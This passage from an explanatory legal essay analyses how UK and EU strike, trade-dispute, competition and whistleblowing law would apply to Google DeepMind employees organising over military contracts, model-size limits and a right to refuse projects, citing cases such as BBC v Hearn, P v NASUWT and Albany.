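DeepMind's management rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service (Communication Workers Union, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). If talks fail, unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to compel recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). At the start of December, a vote among about 1,200 London staff was approaching,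 and the union needed only more votes for than against (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). Another union, Prospect, can now recruit in Google's UK offices under a new right of access to workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that staff can bargain over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts they work on. The company is largely right about compulsory bargaining, which covers pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to discuss more. But a union may call a strike over a wider range of subjects, and it does not need recognition to do so.

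### What makes a strike lawful in Britain

Strikers in Britain usually breach their contracts, and a union that calls them out commits a civil wrong by inducing the breach. Since 1906 Parliament has dealt with this by giving organisers immunity from being sued. The rules for England, Wales and Scotland are now in the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, and a union has to satisfy them in order:

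1. The union must have a trade dispute, meaning a dispute between workers and their own employer about certain employment matters.
2. It must hold a secret ballot of the members it intends to call out, and win a majority.
3. It must give the employer notice of the action.

If the union misses a step, the employer can get an injunction, often within days, and claim damages. The law caps those damages at £1 million even for the largest unions, far less than the American dockworkers' union had to pay for its Soviet cargo boycott.

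The Employment Rights Act 2025 made the procedure for industrial action easier. Since February 2026, a union has had to give 10 days' notice of action instead of 14, and a ballot result has lasted 12 months instead of six. The Act also repeals the requirement that at least half of the eligible members vote, but only from a date that ministers set. It did not change the definition of a trade dispute or lift the ban on secondary action.

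The 2025 Act also strengthened protection against unfair dismissal for employees who join a lawful, official strike. This protection could previously end after 12 weeks, but it now applies however long the strike lasts. Union members who stop work without their union's authority generally cannot claim unfair dismissal. If CWU members at DeepMind began a research strike on their own initiative, they could lose their jobs and have no remedy.

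### Whether a military contract or a model's size can cause a trade dispute

Section 244, *Meaning of "trade dispute" in Part V*, lists the permitted subjects. They include terms and conditions of employment, physical working conditions, dismissals, the allocation of work, discipline, and procedures for negotiating about these things. The dispute must relate "wholly or mainly" to subjects on the list, so a union cannot rely on a minor employment demand attached to a political campaign.

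DeepMind's staff would have to overcome the same obstacle as the union in BBC v Hearn (1977). The union planned to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid, and the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested, however, that there might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

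DeepMind's staff are asking for something very like that term. But in Universe Tankships (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer write the union's position into employment contracts. Parliament also tightened the test that year. Until then, a dispute only had to be "connected with" a listed subject.

The best precedent for a right to refuse is P v NASUWT (2003). Teachers voted not to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had taken back, and he sued their union. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a dispute over whether the head teacher could order them to teach him was about their terms and conditions of employment. A dispute over whether DeepMind can order a researcher to adapt Gemini for a military customer looks similar.

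| Demand | Closest subject on the list | Would a court find a trade dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries | None | Probably not |
| Train no model above a certain size | None | Probably not |
| Create an ethics body that can veto contracts | None | Probably not |
| Create an ethics body that hears objections to assignments | Procedures about terms and conditions | Probably |
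| Let each employee refuse projects on moral grounds | Terms and conditions | Probably |
| Make nobody redundant because of automation | Dismissals | Yes |

A union that made all these demands would have to show that the employment demands were the main ones. In Mercury v Scott-Garner (1983), telephone engineers refused to connect a private competitor to British Telecom's network and said they feared for their jobs. The Court of Appeal thought the engineers were mainly opposing the government's policy of ending the state monopoly, partly because their union had not relied on its existing job security agreement. Google could cite the CWU's public statements about DeepMind, which concentrate on weapons and surveillance, as evidence that the employment demands were secondary.

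The dispute must also concern the employer's own workers. Old Square Chambers summarises a 1998 case in which a judge granted an injunction against strikes at a London hospital trust because he thought they were political. The Court of Appeal upheld the injunction for a different reason. The union wanted guarantees for a private operator's future employees, and the trust's staff could not have a trade dispute about another employer's workforce. On that reasoning, DeepMind staff could not lawfully strike to win a right of refusal for researchers at OpenAI.

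### Striking at two labs on the same day

Staff at rival labs may strike on the same day if each group has a trade dispute with its own employer and the union has met the ballot and notice rules for each. University staff did this in November 2022, when their union called strikes on the same three days at 150 universities that compete for students and research money.

The union loses its immunity if it calls a strike among people whose employer is not a party to the dispute. Section 224 of the 1992 Act classes this as secondary action and treats each employer's dispute with its own staff as separate. If only Birch's researchers had a dispute, Alder's researchers could not strike in support. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban on secondary action in RMT v United Kingdom (2014), although it accepted that sympathy strikes are part of trade union freedom.

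British courts apply the rule strictly even within a corporate group. In Dimbleby v NUJ (1984), a journalists' union was in dispute with a newspaper publisher and told its members at another newspaper not to send copy to a printing company with the same owners as the publisher. The House of Lords held that the printing company was not a party to the dispute. This matters to AI labs because their London staff often work for a British subsidiary, while their Californian colleagues work for the American parent.

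### A research strike as partial performance

In a research strike, employees would come to work and withhold only important improvements. British law calls this industrial action short of a strike, and a union has to ask about it separately on the ballot paper. If the ballot and the dispute are valid, participants have the same protection from dismissal as full strikers. In the United States, they would usually lack that protection.

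The participants may still lose all their pay if an employer such as DeepMind tells them in advance that it will not accept partial work. In Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets (1989), a council housing officer joined a boycott of enquiries from councillors for about five weeks but did the rest of his job. He later cleared the backlog in under three hours. The Court of Appeal held that the council owed him nothing for those weeks, because it had told him beforehand that it would not accept partial work and would treat anything he did as voluntary.

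An employer that does accept partial work can deduct a proportionate amount. In Miles v Wakefield (1987), a registrar refused to conduct weddings on Saturday mornings, and the House of Lords let the council withhold the pay for those hours, 3/37 of his salary. The deduction would be much harder to calculate if employees held back an improvement to Gemini.

It might also be hard to prove that a researcher was withholding ideas, because her contract does not require her to produce them at a set rate. But in British Telecommunications v Ticehurst (1992), which concerned a manager taking part in a "withdrawal of goodwill", the Court of Appeal held that an employee with discretion over her work breaches her contract if she uses that discretion to disrupt the business. A researcher who finds a better training method and keeps quiet because of the union's plan would therefore be in breach, but a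 colleague who finds nothing would not. DeepMind could ask both to confirm in writing that they were working normally, and send home without pay anyone who refused.

A researcher who expects DeepMind to refuse partial work loses no more pay by stopping completely than by doing part of her job, and she avoids working unpaid.

Strike law differs widely within the EU because each member state sets its own rules. In Germany, only a union can lawfully call a strike, and only over an issue that a collective agreement could settle. French employees in private companies can strike without a union or a ballot, but French courts do not regard a deliberate slowdown as a strike. A research strike that took the form of a slowdown could therefore lead to dismissal in Paris even if the same action in London would not.

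### Whether an employee can break competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act can apply to anyone who joins an agreement, so American employees need the labour exemption. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union instead forbids anticompetitive agreements between undertakings, and anticompetitive decisions by their associations. The EU's Court of Justice defined an undertaking in Höfner (1991) as any entity engaged in economic activity, which includes companies and self-employed people but generally not employees.

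In Becu (1999), a case about Belgian dockers who had a legal monopoly on certain port work, the Court of Justice held that the dockers were part of the companies they worked for and were not undertakings, either individually or as a group. If 300 employees of Alder and Birch promise one another to stop training a model, Article 101 therefore probably does not cover their agreement. Unlike the American exemption, this conclusion does not depend on their wanting better working conditions.

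The employees' position changes if the two labs accept the limit, because companies are undertakings. In Albany (1999), a Dutch textile company objected to joining a compulsory pension fund that employers and unions had set up for the whole industry. The Court of Justice held that Article 101, which would otherwise make industry-wide wage agreements illegal, does not apply to agreements that result from collective bargaining and aim to improve conditions of work and employment.

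Albany could protect an agreement between several labs and a union that lets staff refuse certain assignments. A promise by the labs not to train models above a certain size would probably not be protected, even if a union had negotiated it, because its purpose is to limit a product. The American cases on butchers' hours and plumbing contracts set much the same limit for unions.

Self-employed people have less protection. In FNV Kunsten (2014), a Dutch union negotiated minimum fees for freelance musicians who stood in for orchestra members. The Court of Justice held that genuinely self-employed musicians are undertakings, so the agreement was exempt only if the substitutes were "false self-employed", meaning their situation was comparable to that of employees. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines go further by letting people who work alone bargain collectively over working conditions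 if, for instance, they earn at least half their work income from one client. A freelance engineer who tunes models only for Alder might qualify, but a consultant with ten clients would have more difficulty.

Senior employees can also involve their companies without meaning to. In Slovenská sporiteľňa (2013), a bank argued that its employee had attended a cartel meeting without authority. The Court of Justice held that the bank could be liable without proof that the employee had authority. A research director who discusses a joint pause with rivals therefore creates a risk for her company in Europe too, though the Commission would fine the company, not her.

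The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains nearly the same prohibition, and British courts still generally follow EU case law from before 2021. A separate British offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, applies to individuals who agree to bring about certain arrangements between competing companies, including arrangements to limit production. The individual does not have to be an undertaking, so a prosecutor could try to use the offence against organisers who secretly negotiated a pause between two labs. Organisers have a defence if they did not intend to hide the arrangements from customers or the competition authority, so campaigning in public is much safer.

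### A group with members in London and California

American antitrust law can reach an employee who works in London. In Hartford Fire v. California (1993), the US Supreme Court let a Sherman Act case proceed against London reinsurers who had allegedly agreed to refuse certain kinds of American business. If researchers in London and San Francisco join the same pledge, and it reduces the supply of AI models in the United States, a plaintiff could sue members of both groups. Collecting from the Londoners would be harder because the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 forbids British courts to enforce a foreign judgment for multiple damages, but the plaintiff could still try to collect from a defendant's shares or bank account in America.

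The group would also struggle to act at short notice. Californian employees with a complaint about their own working conditions can walk out the same day without a union, whereas a union in London has to hold a ballot and then give 10 days' notice. If London union members joined a Californian walkout a day later without a ballot, they could lose the right to claim unfair dismissal. The group would do better to wait for the London ballot before setting a date.

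The same demands could work in both places if each group asked its own employer for the right to refuse certain assignments. The Californians would have to stop all work to be reasonably safe from dismissal, while the Londoners could hold a research strike and risk only their pay. Promising to stay out until the other group's employer gives in would be legally risky for both groups. In London, it could turn a lawful strike into secondary action, and American secondary boycott law creates a similar problem.

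Employees in London who only sign a letter are usually harder to dismiss than those in California, because British employers need a fair reason and must follow a fair procedure. Employees currently qualify for this protection after two years in the job, and from January 2027 they will qualify after six months. British law also forbids discrimination over philosophical beliefs. In Grainger v Nicholson (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify as a protected belief, so a serious belief that AI endangers humanity might qualify too. The employer could still object to the way an employee expressed that belief.

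DeepMind researchers have had another reason for caution, because their contracts barred them for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend these clauses after a former researcher, Sofia Liguori, made them public. Even without an amendment, such a clause cannot stop a worker in Britain from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. The law can protect a disclosure based on a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the employer has broken no law. But a worker is much safer telling her employer or a designated regulator than telling colleagues at a rival lab.
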